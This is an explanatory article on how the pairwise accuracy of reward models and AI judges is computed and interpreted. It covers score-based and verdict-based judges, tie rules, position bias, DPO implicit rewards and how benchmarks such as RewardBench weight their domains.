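# How accurately reward models choose the better of two responses

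## What is a reward model, and what does a two-way comparison ask of it?

A reward model evaluates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use it in place of human judgement to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses the language model has written. The language model being evaluated is called the policy model, because in reinforcement learning a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here are words. The most common test of a reward model gives it pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled "better". The share of pairs in which the reward model chooses that response is its pairwise accuracy.

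### Why training needs a stand-in

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large amount of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who described OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this goal differs from helping the person who typed the prompt. Training on good answers written by people gets closer, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly odd synonym, since both are departures from the human text.

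In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued that having people grade everything a model does while it trains would take far too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their work with simulated robots and Atari games, people instead compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers fitted a reward function to those choices and used it to grade the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

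Some tasks don't need a learned reward model, because a short program can check the response, for example by comparing the final number in a maths problem with the known answer. But *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that training on such checkable rewards has mostly been limited to mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where clean reference answers exist. Advice, summaries and most ordinary conversation have no reference answers, so the developer needs a model that has learned what people like.

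### From a choice to a training example

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg to keep the yolk soft. One response recommends six minutes in boiling water, then a cold rinse. The other recommends twelve minutes, in a warmer tone and with a tip about salt. The first is better because twelve minutes would harden the yolk. The question is the prompt, the six-minute answer is the chosen response, the twelve-minute answer is the rejected response, and the three together make up a preference pair. The pair records which response was chosen, but not why or by how much it was better.

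Developers have collected such pairs in several ways. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they continued the conversation with the one they found more helpful. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses at once, which is quicker because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes more than a million comparisons in which annotators also rated the strength of their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta used these ratings to train the reward model to separate the two scores more widely when the preference was strong. Lambert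 writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Llama 3 team later dropped this method because the gains had shrunk, and that the most common practice is still to keep only which response was preferred.

A language model can also do the choosing in place of a person. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had one of Google's language models choose between summaries and trained a reward model on its choices. Human evaluators preferred the summaries of a policy model trained with this reward model to those of a baseline without such training 71% of the time. With human labels the figure was 73%, not a statistically significant difference. The researchers estimated that the machine labels cost less than a tenth as much.

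### What developers do with the scores

The first main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the policy model drifts from its starting point, partly because the reward model was trained only on responses similar to the early ones and its scores may be unreliable for very different ones. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train InstructGPT, and found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

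The second use, best-of-N sampling, is much simpler. The policy model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2* that this doesn't change the policy model's weights, so all the extra computation happens when the model is used. The Llama 2 team combined selection with training by sampling several answers per prompt, keeping the best one and training the policy model on it.

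Best-of-N sampling works as long as the reward model gives the best response the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores. A two-way comparison tests the order of the scores but not their size.

### From choices to scores

People supply choices, while reinforcement learning wants a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every item a score and assumes that the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

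P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

This is the logistic function of a − b. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Christiano and colleagues compared it to chess's Elo ratings, which use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

To train a reward model, the developer runs through the preference pairs and penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the choice that the person actually made. The penalty, or loss, for one pair is

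loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives the six-minute egg a score of 1.2 and the twelve-minute egg 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability of the human choice would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training changes the model's weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The size of the push on that difference equals the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response, which is 0.27 with the original scores and 0.73 with the swapped ones. Once the chosen response leads by 3 points, the loss is down to 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training.

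Adding 100 to both egg scores does not change the predicted preference, because the difference is still 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even adding a different constant for every prompt leaves the predicted preferences the same. So if an answer about eggs scores 1.2 and an answer about tax returns scores 3.0, that does not show that the tax answer is better. The training data does not determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

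The logistic curve described people's choices fairly well in one check. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sorted test pairs by the gap between the two scores and measured how often people had picked the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the results lay close to the curve, while a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. People sometimes click the wrong button even when one response is clearly better, but the plain formula lets the chance of this fall to zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted for this by assuming that one answer in ten was random.

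A deeper worry is that a single score may be unable to represent people's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem justifies a single scale of utility only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, and the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* argues that the preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of them. These preferences shift with context and framing, and on complicated questions they can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three choices, so a reward model that works by scores must get at least one of those pairs "wrong". Some of the apparent error in an accuracy figure may be of this kind, though it is hard to know how much.

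### Three kinds of judge

A classifier reward model is a language model whose final layer, which normally predicts the next token, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers usually train it on preference pairs with the loss above.

The second kind of reward model is a by-product of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the trained model implies a reward for each response. This reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The reference model is normally the model before DPO training. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the shared term, so anyone with access to both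 models' probabilities can use them to judge which response is better.

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text. Depending on its instructions, it gives a verdict such as "A" or "B", or a grade from 1 to 10, often after writing out reasoning that a person can check. Any capable chat model can do this, although some developers train models specially for it.

### Why the two-way comparison became the test

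A test made of preference pairs works for all three kinds of judge, which is a good part of its appeal. The pairs also match the data that most reward models learned from. Because the scores have no fixed zero, it makes sense to check whether an egg answer's score of 1.2 is higher than the worse answer's score, but little sense to check whether 1.2 is correct. Christiano and colleagues also reported that in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning.

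Until 2024, however, developers mostly collected their own preference pairs, trained on most of them and reported accuracy on the rest. Meta, for instance, held back 1,000 examples from each batch of annotations. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Their reward models predicted the choices of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. This is a sensible way to check whether a reward model has picked up the habits of particular people, but because each laboratory tested on different data, it doesn't show whether a score of 72.4% is better or worse than another laboratory's 65%.

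*Llama 2* shows how much the choice of test set can change a reward model's measured accuracy. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs and 80.0% on a set from Stanford. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model from the group that assembled the Stanford set, scored 75.7% on that set but 52.8% on Meta's pairs, which is close to guessing. Even within Meta's helpfulness pairs, the accuracy of Meta's model ranged from 80.7% where annotators had called one response significantly better to 54.7% where they could barely choose. The same model would have scored higher overall on a test set with more pairs in which one response was clearly better.

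Human disagreement also makes the older figures harder to interpret. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues matched the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers matched each other (66.9%). For this reason, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling on the commonly reused test sets at between 60 and 70%. Several of the newer preference datasets had no test set.

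On 20 March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, released a shared set of test pairs with common code and a public leaderboard. Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024) reported results for more than 30 reward models. People verified the chosen response in each pair, and many of the choices depend on something that can be checked, such as a bug in a program. Two reward models that Lambert and colleagues tested show how results on RewardBench can differ from those on older test sets. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B and a Mistral-7B model by the developer Ray2333 both averaged 74.3% on the older sets. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, the first scored 76.8% and the second 50.7%, which is about what random guessing would score.

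## How is accuracy computed when the model gives each response a score?

To test a classifier reward model on a pair, the evaluator runs it twice, once for each response, and checks which score is higher. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, then over N test pairs

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[r(x, y_chosen) > r(x, y_rejected)].

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the inequality inside the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Lambert and colleagues used the formula for RewardBench in 2024. Zhou and Li (2026) also use it in *RMGAP*, for a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to different users' preferences.

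*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, being both alive and dead until someone looks in the box. The second answer is identical except that it wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The third repeats this error and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and the longer wrong answer 4.66.

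The correct answer, which scores 4.48, forms a test pair with each of the two wrong answers. The short wrong answer scores lower, at 4.47, so the indicator for that pair is 1. The longer one scores higher, at 4.66, so the indicator for that pair is 0. The accuracy on the two pairs is 50%.

### What the formula leaves out

The model scored the correct answer 0.01 higher than the wrong one in the first pair and 0.18 lower in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps correspond to probabilities of 50.2% and 45.5% that the correct answer is better. Both are close to 50%, but the first pair counts as right and the second as wrong. The size of the lead doesn't affect accuracy, so a lead of 5 points would have counted the same as the lead of 0.01.

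Only the order of the scores affects accuracy, so an evaluator could double every score, take exponentials, or even use a different order-preserving transformation for each prompt without changing the result. This is convenient because reward models don't share a scale. Malik and colleagues note that score ranges can differ widely between models, so they converted scores to ranks before comparing the preferences of several reward models. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of some classifier models and found that few of the distributions were bell-shaped and even fewer were centred on zero. A gap of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the same model's scores usually vary.

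Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how far apart they score good and bad responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this separation as a property distinct from accuracy, because reinforcement learning can be very slow when the gaps are small, however accurate the ranking is.

Accuracy is also more sensitive to noise when a model's average scores for chosen and rejected responses are close together, according to Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. The RewardBench code therefore began to log both averages and the margin between them. The hypothesis was that better reward models have better margins, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the accuracy formula.

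Rounding alone could change the result for the cat. Many developers run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 4 and 8, its representable values are 0.03125 apart, so 4.47 and 4.48 would both round to 4.46875, and the narrow win would become a tie.

### The link to the area under the ROC curve

Pairwise accuracy is closely related to the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, an older measure of how well a score separates two groups, such as sick and healthy patients. For each possible cut-off for calling a patient sick, the curve plots the share of sick patients who score above it against the share of healthy patients who do. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly drawn sick patient scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one, with a tie counting as half.

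For a single prompt with m good responses and n bad ones, the area is

area = (1/mn) × Σ (1[r(good) > r(bad)] + ½ × 1[r(good) = r(bad)]),

where the sum runs over all mn ways of pairing a good response with a bad one. Apart from the half credit for ties, this is pairwise accuracy on those pairs. The cat prompt has one good answer and two bad ones, so its area is one half. RM-Bench as a whole has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one for each prompt, in different styles, and a model's average over the nine comparisons is the area for that prompt.

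Accuracy across a whole benchmark is the average of these areas, weighted by the number of pairs each prompt contributes. It generally differs from the area computed by pooling all the responses. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers about eggs score 1.2 and 0.2, and those about tax returns score 3.0 and 2.5. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so accuracy is 100%. Pooling adds two comparisons across prompts, and in one of them the chosen egg answer (1.2) scores below the rejected tax answer (2.5), so the area falls to 75%. Training on preference pairs doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, so the pooled figure would penalise the model for something it wasn't trained to do.

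### When two scores are equal

The strict inequality counts a tie as wrong, so a useless model that gives every response the same score gets 0%. It would get 50% if ties earned half credit, which is also what it would average if the evaluator broke ties by tossing a coin. It would get 100% if the formula had "at least as high as" in place of "higher than".

Classifier models output long decimals and rarely tie, except through rounding. Ties are much more common when a chat model grades each response separately from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that chat models used this way tend to give several responses the same grade. In most of RewardBench 2, the model has to pick one correct response out of four, and the researchers split the credit when a chat model's top grade is tied. A correct response that shares the top grade with one other response earns 0.5, with two others 0.33, and with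 all three 0.25.

A result from Zhou and Li may show the effect of having no such rule. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, scored responses one at a time, its pairwise accuracy was 43.77% overall and 32.96% on writing tasks, below the 50% expected from guessing. When it ranked all the candidates together, its accuracy was 58.23%. The model may have scored the worse responses higher when it graded them one at a time, but frequent ties would produce the same pattern. A judge that tied on 30% of pairs and got 62.5% of the others right would score 43.75% under the strict formula and 58.75% with half credit for ties. Comparing a grading judge with a classifier therefore requires knowing the tie rule.

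Razin and colleagues define accuracy in a way that also covers pairs in which neither response is better. They compare the sign (1, 0 or −1) of the difference between the model's two scores with the sign of the difference between the two true rewards. The model is right if the signs match. When one response is truly better, a tied score counts as wrong, just as under the strict inequality. When the two are equally good, only a tied score counts as right, and any gap counts as wrong, whether it is 0.01 or 5. In practice, a classifier that outputs long decimals would fail nearly every such pair.

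### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2 treats equally good answers more leniently in its "Ties" subset of 102 prompts, which the researchers wrote by hand with some help from AI models. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

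Malik and colleagues score the subset with a weighted combination of two tests, though their paper doesn't give the weights. One test requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect answer. The other requires the margin between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 4.2 and the wrong answer, brown, 3.0. All three correct answers score higher than brown, so the model passes the first test. It also passes the second, because the lowest correct score is 1.2 above brown's, and the highest and lowest correct scores are only 0.8 apart. If red scored 6.0 instead, the correct scores would be spread over 1.8 and the model would pass only the first test.

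Unlike ordinary accuracy, this metric uses the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the result, because both gaps double. Taking exponentials does change it. The original scores become roughly 148, 99, 67 and 20, so the lead over brown is 47 and the spread among the correct answers is 82. The model now fails the second test, even though the order of the scores is the same.

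Reward models with similar average scores can differ widely on the Ties subset. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined preference data but started from different language models. The best one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6 on Ties, and the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model from Ai2, scored 60.6. Their averages over all of RewardBench 2 were closer, at 73.3 and 68.2.

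### Scoring with a DPO-trained model

A DPO-trained model has no output for a score, so the evaluator uses the reward implied by its probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes its logarithm a sum over tokens. The evaluator calculates this sum under the trained model π and under the reference model π_ref, and counts the pair as right if

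log [π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)] > log [π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)].

The constant in front of the logarithm doesn't affect the order of the responses, so it can be left out. Each pair takes four runs because each of the two models must process both responses.

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 under the trained model and −46 under the reference model, and the rejected response has −30 and −33. Each response's score is the difference between its two log-probabilities, which measures how much training raised its probability. The chosen response scores 6 and the rejected one 3, so the pair counts as correct, even though the trained model still assigns the rejected response a far higher probability, perhaps because it is shorter.

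When the reference model isn't available, Liu and colleagues set π_ref to 1, which leaves only the trained model's probability. In the example, the comparison becomes −40 against −30, and the pair is counted as wrong. Lambert and colleagues explain that this shortcut penalises longer responses, because every extra token adds a negative number to the sum.

Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench to measure how much accuracy DPO models lose when they are scored without the reference model. They tested models from Ai2's Tulu 2.5 series, with a DPO version and a classifier version trained on each of four preference datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

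| Training data | DPO with reference | Classifier | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

Removing the reference model lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points and brought two of the four models below 50%. The DPO models had beaten the classifiers on every dataset, but without the reference model they did worse than the classifiers.

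Lambert and colleagues tested 14 DPO models on RewardBench with and without their reference models. Removing the reference model lowered average accuracy for all 14, by between 4.5 points (Qwen1.5-7B-Chat) and 18 points (Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct). Accuracy fell most on safety and the harder chat pairs. On reasoning, it hardly changed for most models and improved for several, probably because many of the pairs are programs that differ by only a token or two, so length has almost no effect.

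Using the wrong reference model can be worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. This is a practical problem because some developers, including those of the Qwen chat models, don't clearly document which reference model they used. The Qwen models' accuracy on the easier chat pairs rose by 25 to 36 points when they were scored without a reference. Perhaps the evaluators had used the wrong one, although the same models did well with that reference on other sections.

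It is still unclear whether DPO models make better judges than classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that they do on RM-Bench, but Zhou and Li found the opposite on *RMGAP*, where the classifier version of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B scored 62.68% and the DPO version 55.38%. But RM-Bench mostly tests whether a model can spot an error, while *RMGAP* tests whether it can match a response's style to what the user asked for.

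### Models that give several scores

Some reward models output a list of scores, such as one each for correctness, readability and verbosity. Liu and colleagues compare these lists element by element. This gives a clear answer when one response scores higher on every dimension. When each response is ahead on some dimensions, the evaluator needs a further rule, such as a weighted average, and the choice of weights can change which response wins. Suppose response A gets 3.2 for correctness and 2.0 for readability, and response B gets 3.0 and 2.5. B wins by 2.75 to 2.60 with equal weights, but A wins by 2.96 to 2.90 if correctness gets 80% of the weight.

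Using the correctness score alone does not fully avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues examined the correctness and verbosity scores from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large Nvidia model, and found that correctness clearly separated chosen from rejected responses only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

An evaluator may also read the wrong number from a model's output and still get an accuracy figure. Interconnects notes that some public reward models should have more than one output and that others need custom code to handle the output properly. It advises checking a downloaded model before trusting it.

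### From pairs to one figure

Benchmarks usually cover several domains, and the overall score depends on how those domains are weighted. Computing accuracy over all pairs together gives every pair the same weight, so the largest domain affects the score most. Averaging the domains' accuracies instead makes each domain count equally, so a pair in a small domain affects the score more than a pair in a large one.

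RewardBench mixes the two methods. Within the Chat, Chat Hard and Safety sections, every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues give maths and code equal weight although there are 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs, so one maths pair counts as much as 2.2 code pairs. A fifth section gives equal weight to each of the older test sets, which range from 221 to 9,000 pairs. The final score is a weighted average of the five sections, in which the fifth counts half as much as each of the others because the older sets are noisy and their tasks are less clearly defined. If every pair counted equally, the older sets would make up about 85% of the score.

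Two of the models on the original leaderboard show that the weighting can decide which one comes out ahead.

| | Pairs | Eurus-RM-7b | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Safety | 740 | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Older test sets | about 17,200 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Published score | | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| Four main sections, weighted by pairs | 2,985 | 83.3 | 84.7 |

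Eurus leads in the published score largely because it is more than eight points ahead on Chat Hard. When the four main sections are weighted by their number of pairs, Starling leads because it scores higher on Safety and Reasoning, which contain nearly three quarters of the pairs. The last row is approximate because the Reasoning scores already include the adjustment for mathematics and code. With equal weights on the four main sections, Eurus would still lead by 82.8 to 82.7, so leaving out the older sets doesn't explain the reversal.

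The later benchmarks use simpler rules that also make some prompts count more than others. RewardBench 2 takes an unweighted average of its six domains, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 prompts in the largest domain. RM-Bench also gives its four domains equal weight, although it has 529 maths prompts and only 129 chat prompts. internlm2-7b-reward, which is unusually good at the maths prompts, came tenth in the published ranking. Weighting the domain scores by the number of prompts would move it up to third among the twenty models listed.

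Neither way of weighting the domains is the correct one, because the number of pairs in a domain mostly reflects how much usable data the researchers could find or make, and equal weights assume that users care equally about every domain. For a developer who wants a reward model for a coding assistant, accuracy on code is more useful than either average.

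## How is accuracy computed when the model states a verdict?

A generative reward model writes text, so the evaluator has to turn that text into a right or wrong answer. The evaluator puts the prompt and both responses into a template that explains the task and labels the responses A and B, then runs the model on it. The model may write out its reasoning before it states a verdict. A short program then finds the verdict in the text and checks which response had that label. If the better response, the six-minute egg answer, was labeled B and the output ends with "B", the pair counts as right.

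Once the verdict is known, accuracy is the share of pairs the model judges correctly, as for a classifier. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply one formula to both kinds of model in *PRMB*, a benchmark of replies to therapy clients. But a stated verdict can depend on the wording of the template and on which response comes first, and the output sometimes contains no verdict.

### The template and the reasoning

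*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct and the other is wrong. The simplest template asks only for the label of the better response. A longer one, borrowed from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, tells the judge to write its own answer to the question, then analyse both responses and choose one of five verdicts, ranging from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The researchers treated "better" and "much better" as the same verdict. If their program couldn't find a verdict, for instance because the judge had used up its 4,096 tokens, they let the judge continue once. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with the simple template and 56.6% with the longer one.

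Written reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 65.1% to 50.3%, while that of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed by less than a point. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without reasoning on pairs of answers to legal questions. Four did better with reasoning and one did worse, but no difference exceeded two points.

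### Judging responses together or separately

The evaluator can also have the judge grade each response separately and compare the grades. This removes any effect of order, but the grades often tie. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that showing the responses together makes the task easier in one respect, because the judge only has to pick the better one and doesn't need a scale that means the same thing for every prompt.

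For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested every generative model both by showing it all four responses and asking for the best, and by asking it for a separate grade for each. They reported the better result, on the grounds that nobody has settled how best to prompt a judge.

The choice between grading responses separately and ranking them together can matter a great deal, at least for small models. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, ran 13 small models on four of RewardBench 2's six domains. Qwen3 8B averaged 32.2% with separate grades and 15.3% when it ranked all four responses together, while Mistral 7B averaged 7.9% with separate grades and 30.6% with joint ranking. Qwen3 8B therefore leads by a wide margin with separate grades and Mistral 7B with joint ranking, but they are nearly level if each uses its better method. Across the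 13 models, the average was 17.3% with separate grades and 21.0% with joint ranking. Using the better method for each model would raise the average to 23.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

Reporting the better result is reasonable if developers will also use each model with whichever method works better for it. But this means generative models are scored twice and classifiers only once, and some of the gain will be luck because the same pairs are used both to choose the method and to measure its accuracy. Two models next to each other in the ranking may also have been tested on different tasks.

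### Position bias and the two accuracies

Judges that see both responses often favour one position. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a case where swapping the two responses changes which one the judge prefers. The paper points out that the judge is then right in one order and wrong in the other, so a flip doesn't by itself lower average accuracy.

The precaution against position bias that takes the least compute is to judge each pair once, in random order. Without it, a benchmark that always lists the chosen response first would give 100% to a judge that always says "A". Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the RewardBench pairs for this reason. Random order stops the bias from systematically raising or lowering accuracy, but it also hides the bias, since about half of the pairs whose verdict depends on the order are scored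 as correct.

Running each pair in both orders reveals the flips. The evaluator can then average the two results, as Huang and colleagues do, which gives the order-averaged accuracy. The stricter both-orders accuracy counts a pair as right only if the judge chose the better response both times. If c is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders and f is the share that flip, then

order-averaged accuracy = c + f/2, and both-orders accuracy = c.

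The gap between the two figures is half the flip rate. The table applies this to three hypothetical judges, with all figures in per cent. The sound judge recognises the better response on 80 per cent of the pairs and answers "A" on the rest.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders | Order-averaged accuracy | Both-orders accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
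| Always says "A" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Sound judge that wavers on a fifth of pairs | 80 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 80 |

If the sound judge guessed at random on the difficult fifth instead of answering "A", its order-averaged accuracy would still be 90%, but its both-orders accuracy would rise to 85%.

Tan and colleagues use a slightly more lenient version of both-orders accuracy for JudgeBench. A pair counts as right if the judge picks the correct response in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. The paper gives 50% as the baseline for guessing, but a judge that picked a response at random each time would score only 25% under this rule. GPT-4o's 50.9% is therefore further above chance than a comparison with the paper's baseline would suggest.

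In the JudgeBench experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 with the simple template chose the first response in 624 of 700 runs and scored 7.4%. If its other 76 verdicts all chose the second response, averaging its accuracy over the two response orders would have given a score between 47% and 54%, close to random guessing.

Published figures for better judges differ for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.0% on JudgeBench with Tan and colleagues' longer template and 67.6% when Norman and colleagues judged each pair once. Norman and colleagues also found that its verdict flipped on 38.0% of the pairs. Subtracting half of that from 67.6% gives 48.6%, which is close to the 50.0% from Tan and colleagues, so the scoring rule could explain nearly all of the gap even though the templates also differed.

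### How strongly do recent judges favour a position?

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first response. On MT-Bench, a set of chat responses that human experts had compared, the bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for seven models, including GPT-5.4, which may behave differently with reasoning on.

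Flips are usually more common on hard pairs. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly in both orders, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. This pattern fits an observation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. The scoring rule therefore matters most on difficult benchmarks.

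The strongest judges of late 2026 can be very consistent when the two responses are swapped. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 1.5% of 1,500 RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of 350 JudgeBench pairs. The older and cheaper GPT-4.1 mini picked whichever response came first on 83 of the JudgeBench pairs, and whichever came second on 16.

A judge can also flip often without favouring either position overall. Li and colleagues mainly studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and no text. It chose the first response in 48.4% of its JudgeBench verdicts, close to half, but flipped on 11.1% of the pairs. On 14 of those pairs it chose whichever response came first, and on 25 it chose whichever came second, so the two tendencies mostly cancelled out. Its accuracy was 78.6% with one random order per pair and 74.0%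 when it had to be right in both orders.

The direction of the bias can change with the task, so a bias measured with one template and one kind of response is a poor guide to the bias with another. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in 273 of 329 order-dependent verdicts on text summaries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, and Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench.

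Repeating the same run doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always outputs "A" would give the same verdicts every time. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias and also the highest agreement between repeated runs, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Ties and missing verdicts

Researchers introduced the practice of swapping the responses in 2023. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), they recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Such a tie can be given half credit, which produces the order-averaged accuracy, or no credit, which produces the both-orders accuracy.

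When the judge itself declares a tie, the evaluator can count it as wrong, give it half credit, or leave it out. Suppose a judge gets 60 of 100 pairs right and 20 wrong, and declares 20 ties. It scores 60% if ties count as wrong, 70% if they earn half credit, and 75% if they are left out. Leaving ties out means a judge can raise its score by declaring ties on hard pairs.

On JudgeBench, PandaLM, a small model trained specifically for judging, declared a tie in 479 of 700 runs and scored 13.1%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 nearly always answered "A" with the simple template. With the longer template, which allowed ties, it declared 618 of them, but its score barely changed, at 6.6%.

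Sometimes the program finds no usable verdict. Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b, another specially trained judge, produced 246 such outputs in 700 runs on JudgeBench, including "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". Evaluators can count these as errors, leave them out or run the judge again. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which studies judges that decide whether an AI agent completed its task, retries once and records a failure verdict if there is still no usable verdict. A separate analysis leaves out the unreadable verdicts to check whether they affect the conclusions.

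Leaving out failed runs can bias accuracy unless the failures are random. In that study, the first 15 failures of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell on nine of the software problems, so some inputs were probably more likely to cause them. Counting failures as errors can instead penalize a judge for failures it didn't cause. Li and colleagues got valid outputs from Qwen3.6 27B on 4,998 of 5,172 items, but some of the failures came from the provider's limits on request rates, so the model's accuracy partly reflects the service it ran on. Malik and colleagues note that providers' content filters may similarly have blocked some of RewardBench 2's safety prompts.

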